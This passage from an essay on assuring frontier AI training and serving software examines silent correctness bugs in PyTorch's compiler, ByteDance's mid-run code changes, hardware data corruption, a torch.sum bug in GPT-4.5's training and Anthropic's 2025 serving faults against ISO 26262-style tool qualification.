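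In exchange, the laboratory gets a fixed version supported by evidence and can learn from other people's experience. PyTorch 2.15 made a rewritten backend the default for every job that communicates through NVIDIA's NCCL library. The developers had introduced it as an option only eight weeks earlier, and they kept a setting that restores the old one. A laboratory with a six-month lag would adopt the new backend in late April 2027, after other teams had used it on their own clusters.

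That experience is most useful for failures that people notice. Users soon report a hang because it stops their training run, but they may never notice a slightly wrong gradient.

### Wrong results from PyTorch's compiler

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, rewrites a model's program to make it run faster. One part reads the Python code and records the model's operations as a graph. Another turns the graph into low-level code, which conventional compilers and a GPU compiler called Triton turn into instructions for the chip. Without torch.compile, PyTorch runs the operations one at a time, which its developers call eager mode. Eager mode is a natural reference implementation because a model should give the same answer with or without compilation, apart from rounding.

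Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied cases where the compiled model gave wrong output without a crash or a warning. They started with 2,542 closed reports from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned torch.compile. They removed 581 requests for features or help, 379 reports that did not concern a bug in the compiler, and 1,329 about crashes and other symptoms. Of the remaining 253, they excluded 93 that PyTorch's developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 with no clear cause, which left 116 confirmed correctness bugs.

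Li and colleagues separately examined the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. Wrong output from torch.compile accounted for 57 of them (19.2%), just behind compiler crashes at 19.57%. Developers therefore treat these bugs as serious. The 116 cases amount to about five a month, so a version six months behind might lack around 30 such fixes, though it would also lack any bugs that newer versions had introduced.

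Li and colleagues then tested five automated tools that generate programs to find compiler bugs. They used the 77 bugs they could reproduce on ordinary hardware and match to a specific fix. A tool got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed before the fix and passed after it. Together the five tools found 26 of the 77 bugs (33.8%), and the best two found 12 each.

| Part of the compiler's work | Bugs studied | Bugs in the benchmark | Found by any of the five tools |
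|---|---|---|---|
| Translating operations | 44 | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Recording the graph | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 116 | 77 | 26 |

The most common kind of bug, with 25 cases, involves two names for the same stored numbers. A change made under one name should appear under the other, but the compiler doesn't preserve the link. In some graph bugs, the compiler reuses an outdated recording of the model. In one example, a model steps through a stored list and should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5.

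Five of the ten bugs in the last group came from settings for the underlying compilers. For example, torch.compile passed GCC an option that allows unsafe arithmetic shortcuts, which made its results differ from those of eager mode. A conventional qualification would keep such options fixed and test the compiler with them, for the reasons Bagnara gives.

The most striking example in the study is OLMo, an open language model. According to Li and colleagues, a torch.compile bug stopped it from converging in training, so it never settled at good performance. The bug report they cite has a narrower title, "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which refers to tests that developers run on a model during training. If the bug affected only those test scores, the model's weights may have been sound. Either failed training or wrong scores would make the compiler TI2 under ISO 26262.

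### What existing tests miss

Most of the tools that Li and colleagues tested use differential testing. These tools compile a model, run it once and compare the result with eager mode. A single run can't reveal the fault in the list example, because the first four answers are correct. Four of the 15 missed graph bugs needed a different kind of check, such as repeated runs. Most of the other 11 involved program features that the tools rarely generate, including ordinary Python control code and commands that change how PyTorch runs.

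The tools also sometimes ran a faulty operation without exposing its bug. They missed 16 bugs in translating operations, and in 13 of those cases at least one tool had run the operation, but with inputs that didn't trigger the bug. These bugs appear only with boundary settings or extreme values. Bagnara's loop example shows the same weakness in tests of ordinary compiled code.

The 33.8% detection rate applies only to the bugs in the benchmark. These bugs got past PyTorch's own tests and into a public release, so they are probably more difficult to detect than compiler bugs in general. The benchmark also leaves out bugs nobody has noticed, which could be harder still.

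The second part of the study shows that such bugs remained. Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, which uses language models to identify what triggered each of the 116 old bugs and write rules for recreating those conditions. One rule might be to find a test where two names refer to the same numbers, then add a step that changes those numbers through one name. AlignGuard applied its rules to 341 passing tests from the compiler's main test file, and the altered tests exposed 23 new correctness bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23, marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time of the study.

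One of the new bugs made the sum of the complex numbers 1 and 1 come out as 2 + *i*. The existing test suite had missed it, although the cases that failed differed only slightly from tests in that suite. A team that presented the suite's clean result as validation evidence would have been overconfident.

Another common check compares the results of the same operation on a CPU and a GPU. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, a tool that draws on 7,466 old PyTorch reports and uses language models to write tests for similar mistakes in related functions. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7, and comparing CPU with GPU results would have missed 30 of them.

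Most of the 31 were not numerical errors, which limits what that result shows. Seven were misleading messages, which a CPU-GPU comparison was never likely to find, and one made a function slow. Several broke the commands that set the starting point for random numbers in compiled code, which could prevent engineers from reproducing a run. Only a handful clearly gave wrong numbers in a calculation, such as an incorrect gradient for one commonly used function. Even so, the comparison can miss numerical errors too, because two chips that run the same faulty logic will produce the same wrong answer.

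The comparison is also coarse for numerical errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes *FlashFuzz*, a testing tool that allows a relative difference of 1% and an absolute difference of 0.001, in line with earlier research. A GPU kernel whose results were all 0.5% too large would normally pass.

TransFuzz also casts doubt on whether waiting makes a version safe. Of the 31 bugs it found, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years, so a laboratory running a version six months behind the latest release would still have had nearly all of those 23.

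torch.compile has the kind of fault that tool qualification under ISO 26262 is meant to address, and general automated tests don't find enough of these faults to justify a rating of TD1. A laboratory could make a better case by testing the model it plans to train, because many of the 116 bugs occur only with settings or memory arrangements that a given model may never use. Comparing compiled and eager versions of that model would quickly expose a bug with a large effect, but it could miss bugs that depend on earlier calls or have effects below the noise floor.

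A test suite written from a specification might do better than the five tools, because a specification has to define the edge cases where many of these bugs occur. One of the 116 bugs appeared when a programmer used a negative dimension number, which PyTorch counts back from the last dimension. A rule defining that behaviour would prompt someone to write a test for it. Specifications help less with the memory bugs, which arise from combinations of operations that are each correct alone.

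### If developers slowed down

The lag matters less if laboratories have more time between models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

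PyTorch's contributors would make about 3,300 to 5,000 commits in that time at their current rate. The wait would be far too short for a first qualification like Ferrocene's, but it is close to the roughly three months that Ferrous Systems now takes to release a requalified version. A laboratory that already had a specification and linked tests for a component could therefore renew its evidence during one wait, in time for the next training run.

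Without that groundwork, the laboratory could better use the time to check how it produced the new model. Engineers could go through the wrong-output bugs that PyTorch's developers had fixed since training began and search their own code for the patterns that trigger them. For a run that started six months earlier, they would have about 30 torch.compile bugs to check, which a small team could probably do in 60 days. Bugs in kernels and communication libraries would add to the list.

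The engineers could also replay short stretches of training from saved checkpoints, once with the compiler and once in eager mode. PyTorch 2.10 added two features that help. One makes torch.compile perform exactly the same operations each time. The other computes a fingerprint of every intermediate result, so that engineers can find the first operation where two runs diverge. Comparing fingerprints works only when the results should match bit for bit, as when the same build runs on two sets of machines. Compiled and eager runs usually round differently, so comparing them still requires a tolerance. In the meantime, the engineers could run tests like AlignGuard's on the exact build, along with exact checks of the data loader and the checkpoints.

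A fault found at this stage would no longer be easy to fix, because the weights would already exist. Finding it could still give the laboratory a reason to retrain the model or to avoid using it to develop its successor.

Some criticisms of Amodei's plan would also apply to tool assurance. In response to the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank regulators, Amodei's model for outside monitoring, are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The November proposals partly answer this by calling for legislation. Tool assurance would need the same backing. A laboratory that chose its own tests and judged its own results could let the 90 days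 run out without explaining a disagreement.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Requiring tool qualification could have that effect, because a frontier developer can afford dozens of person-years of work more easily than a new competitor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains more broadly that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Tool assurance is open to a similar criticism. It can show that the software carried out the training engineers specified, but a correctly compiled run can still produce a dangerous model if the training was badly designed.

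Fixing the wait at a number of days is also a weakness, because it sets no standard for the checks. A developer might also avoid the wait altogether by making each model only moderately stronger than the last. A rule that tied the wait to specific evidence would be harder to evade, but someone would have to define that evidence. It would at least have to identify the code that produced the model, which is much harder if engineers change the code during training than if they use one build throughout.

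## ByteDance's training runs: code changed mid-run on 9,600 GPUs

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, routinely edits its training code while a model is training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the software that restarts the company's training jobs after failures and installs new code in them. The paper's figures can be used to estimate what a developer would lose under a configuration freeze.

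### How often the code changes

Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 language-model training jobs. More than a sixth of the incidents were restarts by engineers who wanted to change something.

| Type of incident | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with a clear signal, such as a GPU or disk error | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Failure without one: a hang, a slowdown or an invalid number | 6,096 | 11.0% |
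| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

The manual restarts include changes to the training data and the training method's settings, so a freeze on tools alone would have allowed some of them.

There was only one manual restart for every 81 jobs, probably because most of the jobs were small. Large jobs change far more often. Wan and colleagues show one job on 1,000 GPUs that consisted of 28 runs in ten days, about one every nine hours. Some of these runs ended because of infrastructure failures, and others ended because engineers stopped them to adjust the algorithm or training strategy.

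Some code changes come from the training plan. ByteDance trains a model in up to five stages. Engineers test the algorithm on a small scale, move to the full cluster, change the data mix to strengthen skills such as mathematics, lengthen the inputs from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000, and sometimes finish with specially selected data. Longer inputs, for example, require dividing the work among chips differently. Engineers also react to problems, for instance by skipping a batch of data that makes the loss (the measure of the model's prediction error) jump.

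Other changes make training faster, and engineers can't make all of them in advance. Wan and colleagues say that settings chosen in small tests are often not the best at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports the same problem with Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Training speed fell by 22% when its developers went from 16 machines to 60, and they needed several rounds of tuning to recover it.

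### How a hot update works

ByteDance calls its method of changing a running job a hot update. ByteRobust stops training at once for an urgent change, such as a bug fix. A less urgent change, such as a new optimisation or software version, waits until training next fails, because the job has to restart then anyway. If nothing fails within a set period, for example 24 hours, ByteRobust restarts the job to install the change.

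The wait is usually short on a large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Borrill, 2026, *The Ghost in the Datacenter*), or about one every three hours.

ByteRobust then installs the new code on the same machines and leaves the rest of their software in place. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for a restart that requested all the machines again. Keeping the same machines also makes later failures easier to explain, because a crash after an update can't be caused by a newly assigned bad machine. ByteRobust stores every change in a database so that engineers can trace and reproduce it.

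The same mechanism can undo a change. If an error message points to specific code, ByteRobust immediately restores the previous version. If training crashes for no clear reason, ByteRobust first tests the GPUs and the network and replaces any machine that fails. If all the machines pass, it restarts the job unchanged, in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, ByteRobust removes the recent code changes and restarts it. If training then works, ByteRobust treats the code as the cause, and the responsible team investigates while the run continues.

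### The price of a freeze

Wan and colleagues describe two production runs on 9,600 GPUs. One trained a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every input) with more than 70 billion parameters, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion. In both, engineers started with what Wan and colleagues call a "naive" version of the code and improved it during training. Efficiency, measured as the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for training, rose by a factor of 1.25 in the dense run and 1.58 in the mixture-of-experts run.

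If efficiency rose in a straight line from start to finish, the dense run's average efficiency was 1.125 times its starting level, so the first version of the code would have needed 12.5% more time to do the same work. On the same assumption, the mixture-of-experts run would have needed 29% more time with its first version.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | three months | one month |
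| GPU-hours on 9,600 GPUs | 20.7 million | 6.9 million |
| Rise in efficiency | 1.25 times | 1.58 times |
| Extra time with the first version | 12.5%, or 11 days | 29%, or 9 days |
| Extra GPU-hours | 2.6 million | 2.0 million |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the freeze would have cost about $5 million for the dense model and $4 million for the other. That is close to the generous upper estimate for Ferrocene's first qualification, which is 60 person-years, or €6 million at €100,000 each. But a freeze costs more on a larger run. For a $1 billion training run, it would cost $125 million at the dense model's percentage and $290 million at the other's.

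These figures depend heavily on the assumption that efficiency rose in a straight line. It actually rose in jumps, each time engineers installed a faster version. The penalty for a freeze would have been nearly 25% and 58% if the largest jumps came in the first days, but very small if they came near the end.

The comparison with a naive first version also makes a freeze look worse than it has to be, because a team that knew it had to freeze its code would tune it first. A week of tuning on all 9,600 GPUs would use 1.6 million GPU-hours, less than either estimate in the table, and the team could keep the weights from that week if it was willing to leave that week's training outside the freeze. Still, engineers only think of some improvements later. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run, quotes a team member who said that changes made during the run helped more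 than expected.

A freeze could also be shorter than the whole run. If the mixture-of-experts team had installed new code only once a week, while improving it at the same pace, the run would have taken about 5% longer instead of 29%. This assumes the new code needed almost no testing time. If each week's code had to wait another week for its tests, the run would have taken about 13% longer. Most of the delay therefore depends on how quickly a team can produce evidence about new code. Slotosch and colleagues assumed ten working days per tool, which would use up half of a one-month run before the first update.

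### What the changes broke

Engineers also had to undo some mid-run changes. ByteRobust recorded 20 hot updates and 12 rollbacks in the dense run, and 31 hot updates and 14 rollbacks in the mixture-of-experts run. The share of changes undone is probably lower than the ratio of rollbacks to updates, which is about half, because one update can contain several changes, and the count may not include updates that ByteRobust installed while recovering from a failure.

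In both runs, failures became more frequent towards the end. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to ageing hardware and partly to ByteDance's first use of a feature for training on long inputs, which caused several code failures. Mistakes in code are also common in other large jobs. In one month, jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 crashes from illegal memory access, where a program accesses memory it has not reserved. Wan and colleagues traced 41 of them to the engineers' own code and 21 to the infrastructure.

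These visible failures wasted far less GPU time than a freeze would have. Even if each of the 26 rollbacks had idled the whole cluster for an hour, they would have wasted about 250,000 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 4.6 million for freezing both runs. ByteRobust can save the state of training after every step while slowing training by less than 1%, so little work is lost when a job goes back to older code.

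But a rollback happens only after a problem is detected. ByteRobust checks for crashes, hangs, slowdowns, invalid numbers and large changes in the training measurements, such as a fivefold increase in the loss. A new kernel that made every gradient 1% too small would cause none of these. We can therefore learn little from the 26 rollbacks about the silent bugs that tool qualification is mainly meant to prevent.

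### Logged changes and replayed steps

ByteDance has a stronger check for some changes. After a manual restart, engineers might roll training back several steps and rerun them with the new code. The new loss curve must match the old one bit for bit. This is differential testing with the previous version as the reference and no noise floor. An error in the gradients at one step alters the weights, which normally alters the loss at the next step.

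The check works only for changes that should leave the arithmetic unchanged, such as sending data between chips while they calculate. A correct kernel that rounds differently will usually fail, and a deliberate change to the algorithm or the data always will. In those cases, engineers have to set a tolerance or judge the new curve by eye. Repeating only a few steps may also miss a fault triggered by unusual data, and the check will never catch a bug that was already in the old version.

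ByteDance already does much of the configuration control required in a safety-critical project. Its database of changes resembles the baseline that IEC 61508 requires, and the hot update keeps the surrounding software fixed. If someone finds a bug in code that ran from day 8 to day 11, the records should show which training steps it affected. Without such records, a developer could not tell which software had produced its model. ByteDance trained the mixture-of-experts model with at least a few dozen versions of the software, each used for about a day on average.

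ByteDance has no rule requiring evidence before a change is used. ByteRobust sorts changes by urgency, whereas a safety standard would sort them by the harm they could do. Under ByteDance's system, a new summation kernel and a new log message could both wait for the next failure and go in together. Wan and colleagues describe the bitwise replay as something that might happen after a restart, not as a condition for continuing. Requiring it for every change said to preserve the arithmetic would add little time. If each of the 31 hot updates in the mixture-of-experts run had led to ten minutes of replay, the total would have been about five hours, or 0.7% of the month.

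### When the hardware is wrong

Even perfect software can produce wrong weights, because a chip with a hidden defect sometimes returns a wrong number without signaling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Qualifying the compiler doesn't prevent it, because the chip executes correct instructions incorrectly. In a training run the error spreads, because the chips combine their gradients at every step and one bad gradient affects the update on every machine.

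Such faults are rare on any one chip but happen regularly on a large cluster. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected them to affect training every week or two. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), they caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, or about six of the 419. Both figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

Finding the faulty chip is difficult. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's own diagnostic tool detects only 70% of cases. The tool also once slowed training by removing a limit on the chips' clock frequency.

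ByteDance responded with MiniGPT, a test suite that runs small, exactly repeatable workloads on each machine. Engineers use a test of this type when the loss turns into an invalid number. Every machine loads the same weights into a small model and performs one training step on the same input. The results should match bit for bit, and ByteRobust removes any machine whose result differs.

ByteRobust finds faults that appear only when machines work together by replaying the training job on groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23, it first forms six groups of four consecutive machines. If the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15, one of those four is faulty. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If the fault now appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both groups.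 The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that its fault appears in both replays. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed it.

Some faults cannot be reproduced on demand. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines that miscalculated with one type of number. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) reports that one computer in a data service for ChatGPT at OpenAI corrupted its own programs, and several weeks of stress testing could not reproduce the error. The crashes ended when engineers stopped using that computer.

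Google checks for corruption during training instead. When the measurements from a step look suspicious, its software immediately repeats the step and compares checksums from each chip. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25% of steps were repeated, and that 6% of those involved real hardware corruption. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would mean 250 repeats and 15 cases of real corruption. Repeating so few steps adds little computation, but the software doesn't repeat steps that look normal.

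That gap matters because corruption isn't always obvious. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused spikes in the loss or lasting changes to the weights, while others behaved like harmless numerical noise. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites evidence that a permanent GPU fault can distort a model's weights without visibly affecting the loss.

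Newer detectors look inside the model's calculations. The one in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of injected faults in one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught only 43% and 41%, respectively, of faults that changed ten numbers, compared with 86% and 78% of those that changed 100,000.

A developer would therefore need hardware checks throughout the run even if every tool were qualified. These checks can't replace software tests, because rerunning a step uses the same kernels.

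### The torch.sum bug in GPT-4.5

A software bug can look like a hardware fault if it appears rarely enough. OpenAI had such a bug while training GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, and its engineers later described it in a company video. The run showed several seemingly unrelated symptoms. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI. The cause was a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's ordinary function for adding up numbers. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Behind GPT-4.5*, a consultant's column, that certain patterns in the data sent the function down a rarely used code path, where it accessed the wrong memory. Someone eventually found the bug by reading the code, and fixing it cleared up all the symptoms.

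The published accounts differ on how silent the bug was. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* refers to "silent correctness failures", but in the video the engineers described crashes once every hundred or thousand steps. Both may be right, because a program that reads the wrong memory sometimes crashes and sometimes continues with a wrong number.

Random testing on a few chips would almost certainly have missed the bug. OpenAI hasn't said how many GPUs it used, but suppose there were 10,000 and each was equally likely to trigger the bug. A test on eight GPUs with the same kind of data would then have needed between 125,000 and 1.25 million steps to produce one crash. Testing the model before training would not have helped much either. The tool for such tests in *torchtest2* (2026) could not detect 15 of the 18 known silent training errors in one collection, mostly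 because they were in the software around the model.

A proper qualification suite would have had a better chance, because it doesn't depend on luck to reach rare code. Engineers who measured coverage on torch.sum would have seen that no test used this path, and would have had to write one. Reaching the path might still not have been enough, since Li and colleagues' testing tools ran some faulty operations without exposing the bug. But this fault was a wrong memory access, which a memory checker can report even when the final sum happens to be correct. Coverage tests combined with a memory checker could plausibly have found the bug on a single GPU if the team had thought torch.sum worth the effort, though the vote suggests it would have been a low priority.

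ISO 26262 also lets a team cite a tool's history of use, and torch.sum would have done well by that standard, since PyTorch users call it constantly. But this evidence can mislead, as it could have in OpenAI's data service. Besides the faulty computer, Bronson found a bug there in a library that had been in public use for more than 18 years. The bug could cause a crash only if a signal from the operating system arrived between two particular instructions, a gap of about a ten-billionth of a second. Bronson estimates the chance at one in a hundred million each time the program handled an error, but an overloaded server handled about 10,000 errors a second, enough to crash about every three hours. Other users hadn't noticed the bug because few programs handle errors and receive signals at such rates. A history of use is good evidence only for people who use the tool in a similar way, and very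 few people use PyTorch as a frontier laboratory does.

Other bugs get worse with scale in a predictable way, which makes them much easier to catch with a test suite. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats an unconfirmed account that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 with software that added up gradients in a 16-bit number format. In that format, adding 1 ten thousand times gives only 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. A test that added only a hundred numbers would pass. If the specification stated the largest sum the software had to handle, an engineer would know to test a sum of that size, and could do so on one chip with made-up numbers.

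A freeze would have made the torch.sum bug harder to fix once OpenAI had found it, because even a correction that seems to have been a single line would have needed a delta qualification. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 bugs in three frameworks for training and running large models and found that developers fixed 48% of them by changing ten lines or fewer. A reviewer can read a change of that size in minutes, but a change to a function as basic as addition can affect almost every calculation in the run.

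## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults: what a qualified compiler would have prevented

A model with sound weights still gives bad answers if the software that serves it is faulty. In August and early September 2025, three such faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes each fault in enough detail to judge whether tool qualification would have stopped it. Qualifying the compiler could have prevented only one of the three.

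| Fault | Models affected | What went wrong | Could compiler qualification have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | No |
| Server misconfiguration, from 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability | No |
| Miscompilation, from 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Possibly |

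### The two faults outside the compiler

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the service spread its load, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a request had been misrouted, the user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

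All of those servers could have been running correctly compiled code. A router is also part of the running service, so a safety standard would treat it as product software with its own requirements, not as a tool.

The misconfiguration affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. After Anthropic deployed it on 25 August, an optimisation meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. According to a status notice quoted by the blogger Willison, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours.

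A qualified compiler would have run with the same wrong setting. A scheme that also covered the serving software might have helped. Qualification applies only to listed options, so the servers could have rejected any configuration not on the list. Anthropic hasn't said what the wrong setting was, so it is unclear whether such a list would have excluded it.

Later problems at Anthropic were also outside the compiler. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes: a lower default reasoning level, a caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. The caching bug had passed several code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Only one of the six causes in the two postmortems was a tool fault. Companies choose which failures to write about, so one in six is not a failure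 rate, but it does suggest not spending a whole assurance budget on the compiler.

### How the most probable token disappeared

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token. In both cases, the software has to find the highest probabilities in a long list, which is spread over many chips on TPUs.

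In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The cause was that two steps that should have agreed on the largest probability could run at different precision. Claude's probabilities are in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that handles these steps works natively in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler, which produces the TPU's instructions, converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. The compiler option that allows this is on by default.

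A simplified example shows how a token can get lost this way. In the 16-bit format bf16, a probability of 0.401 becomes about 0.4004. Suppose one step calculates the largest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.401. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the bf16 values. The top token's value is now below 0.401, so the software discards it.

Anthropic later concluded that this was expected behaviour of the compiler option, not a bug. In late August 2025, its engineers deployed new sampling code that handled precision properly, and they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in the approximate top-k operation.

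Top-k finds the *k* largest values in a list. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) presented a fast approximate version for TPUs. It divides the list into bins, keeps only the largest value in each bin, and sorts the values that remain. A value in the true top *k* is lost only if a larger one lands in the same bin. With *L* bins, the expected share of the top *k* it finds is ((*L* − 1)/*L*)^(*k* − 1). The default target in JAX, a Google framework for programming TPUs, is 95%, which takes about 960 bins when *k* is 50.

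This approximation should do little harm in text generation, because the tokens it drops are usually improbable. The most probable token is always the largest in its bin, so a correct implementation never drops it.

The code XLA generated sometimes did lose it, and sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The behaviour also changed with the operations before and after top-k, and with whether debugging tools were on. A compiler can generate different machine code for each batch size and each set of neighbouring operations. On a live service, the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive, which is probably why the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

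Anthropic gave the XLA engineers a small program that reproduced the bug on a TPU and returned correct results on a CPU. It withdrew the new sampling code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there. While the XLA team worked on the compiler, Anthropic switched to exact top-k and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. Exact top-k had once been far too slow, but by then it reduced efficiency only slightly.

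### Whether a list of permitted operations would have helped

Under ISO 26262, XLA would have needed qualification for this use. It can insert errors into the service, and Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on small groups) had missed this one, which points to TCL3.

A qualified tool has a defined scope, and users are expected to stay within it. The scope could have been a list of validated operations that left out approximate top-k until someone had tested it thoroughly on TPUs. Anthropic would then have had to use exact top-k. In August 2025 this would have slowed serving only a little, though the slowdown would have been much greater in earlier years.

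The list could have kept out approximate top-k only if its entry rule had required tests of each operation. Bjarke Roune, a former software lead for Google's TPUv3 chip, describes approximate top-k as a new operation that evidently hadn't been tested enough. But Chern and colleagues had published it in June 2022, three years before the fault, so a list based on age or history of use would probably have included it.

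Such a list has a precedent in TensorRT, an NVIDIA compiler for trained models that has a version for safety functions in cars. NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* explains that version 10 checked each model against a fixed list, the "Minimal Safety Scope", before compiling it. Version 11 drops that check, and the compiler instead accepts or rejects the model during the build. NVIDIA (2026) says in its release notes that the fixed rules had rejected acceptable models, partly because they couldn't account for which operations the compiler would merge.

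A fixed list can also approve operations that later fail. The compiler merges an operation with its neighbours before generating code, so approving the operation by name is weak evidence that the resulting code is correct. Anthropic's bug depended on those neighbouring operations. Exact top-k could have been on the list and still given wrong results when merged with certain others.

More rigorous lists are in preparation for ONNX, an open format for moving models between tools. *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026) describes a working group that is writing a safety profile of ONNX, with an unambiguous definition of each operation. A related project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification, or mathematical proof, to a small set of operations. This work would give testers firm definitions to test against, but a proof about an operation's source code would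 not rule out a miscompilation like the one at Anthropic.

### Whether a test suite would have found the bug

Approximate top-k is easier to test than most numerical operations, because the bin method implies that the largest input must always be in the output. A tester can check this rule with no tolerance for rounding. A test that measured only the share of the top *k* that the operation finds could miss the bug. If the bug dropped only the largest of 50 values, that share would fall by two percentage points, and the default target allows five. Someone writing a specification would have had a good chance of noticing the rule about the largest input.

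The test also has to run with inputs that trigger the bug. Suppose a compiler vendor wanted to cover 256 batch sizes, ten values of *k*, ten vocabulary sizes, two number formats and 20 sets of neighbouring operations, or about a million combinations. At one second each, they would take 12 days on one chip or 17 minutes on a thousand. Real customers use far more combinations, so the vendor would have to choose a sample and could easily miss the one that fails.

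The ONNX Optimizer, another AI tool, rewrites models to make them faster. Its own tests mainly use toy models, a convenient sample that can miss many faults. *OODTE* (2025) compared the outputs of original and optimised models and found discrepancies in 34 of 130 cases. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests of torch.compile.

Anthropic would have had far fewer configurations to test than a compiler vendor. It knew its own models, vocabulary and sampling settings, so it would mainly have had to vary the batch size, which would have meant a few hundred tests per model. ISO 26262 also requires validation in the user's own environment. The tests would have had to run the complete program as compiled for production, because removing top-k or adding debugging output might have hidden the bug. Anthropic would probably have missed this fault if it had relied on a vendor's certificate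 alone, but it would have had a good chance of finding it by validating the compiler in its own configurations.

Freezing the compiler version would not have helped, because the bug was already in it and a change in Anthropic's own code exposed it. Under a strict reading of the standard, using approximate top-k without the workaround was a new use of the tool, so the team would have had to reconsider the evidence before deploying the change.

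NVIDIA plans to automate this kind of validation with a reference checker. The tool will run each of a model's compiled kernels on the target hardware with boundary cases as inputs, compare the output with an independent CPU calculation, and identify the layer if the difference is too large. Anthropic's bug gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on a CPU, so a similar tool for TPUs could have found it if the test cases had included a batch size that triggered the bug.

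### Roune's case for testing over certification

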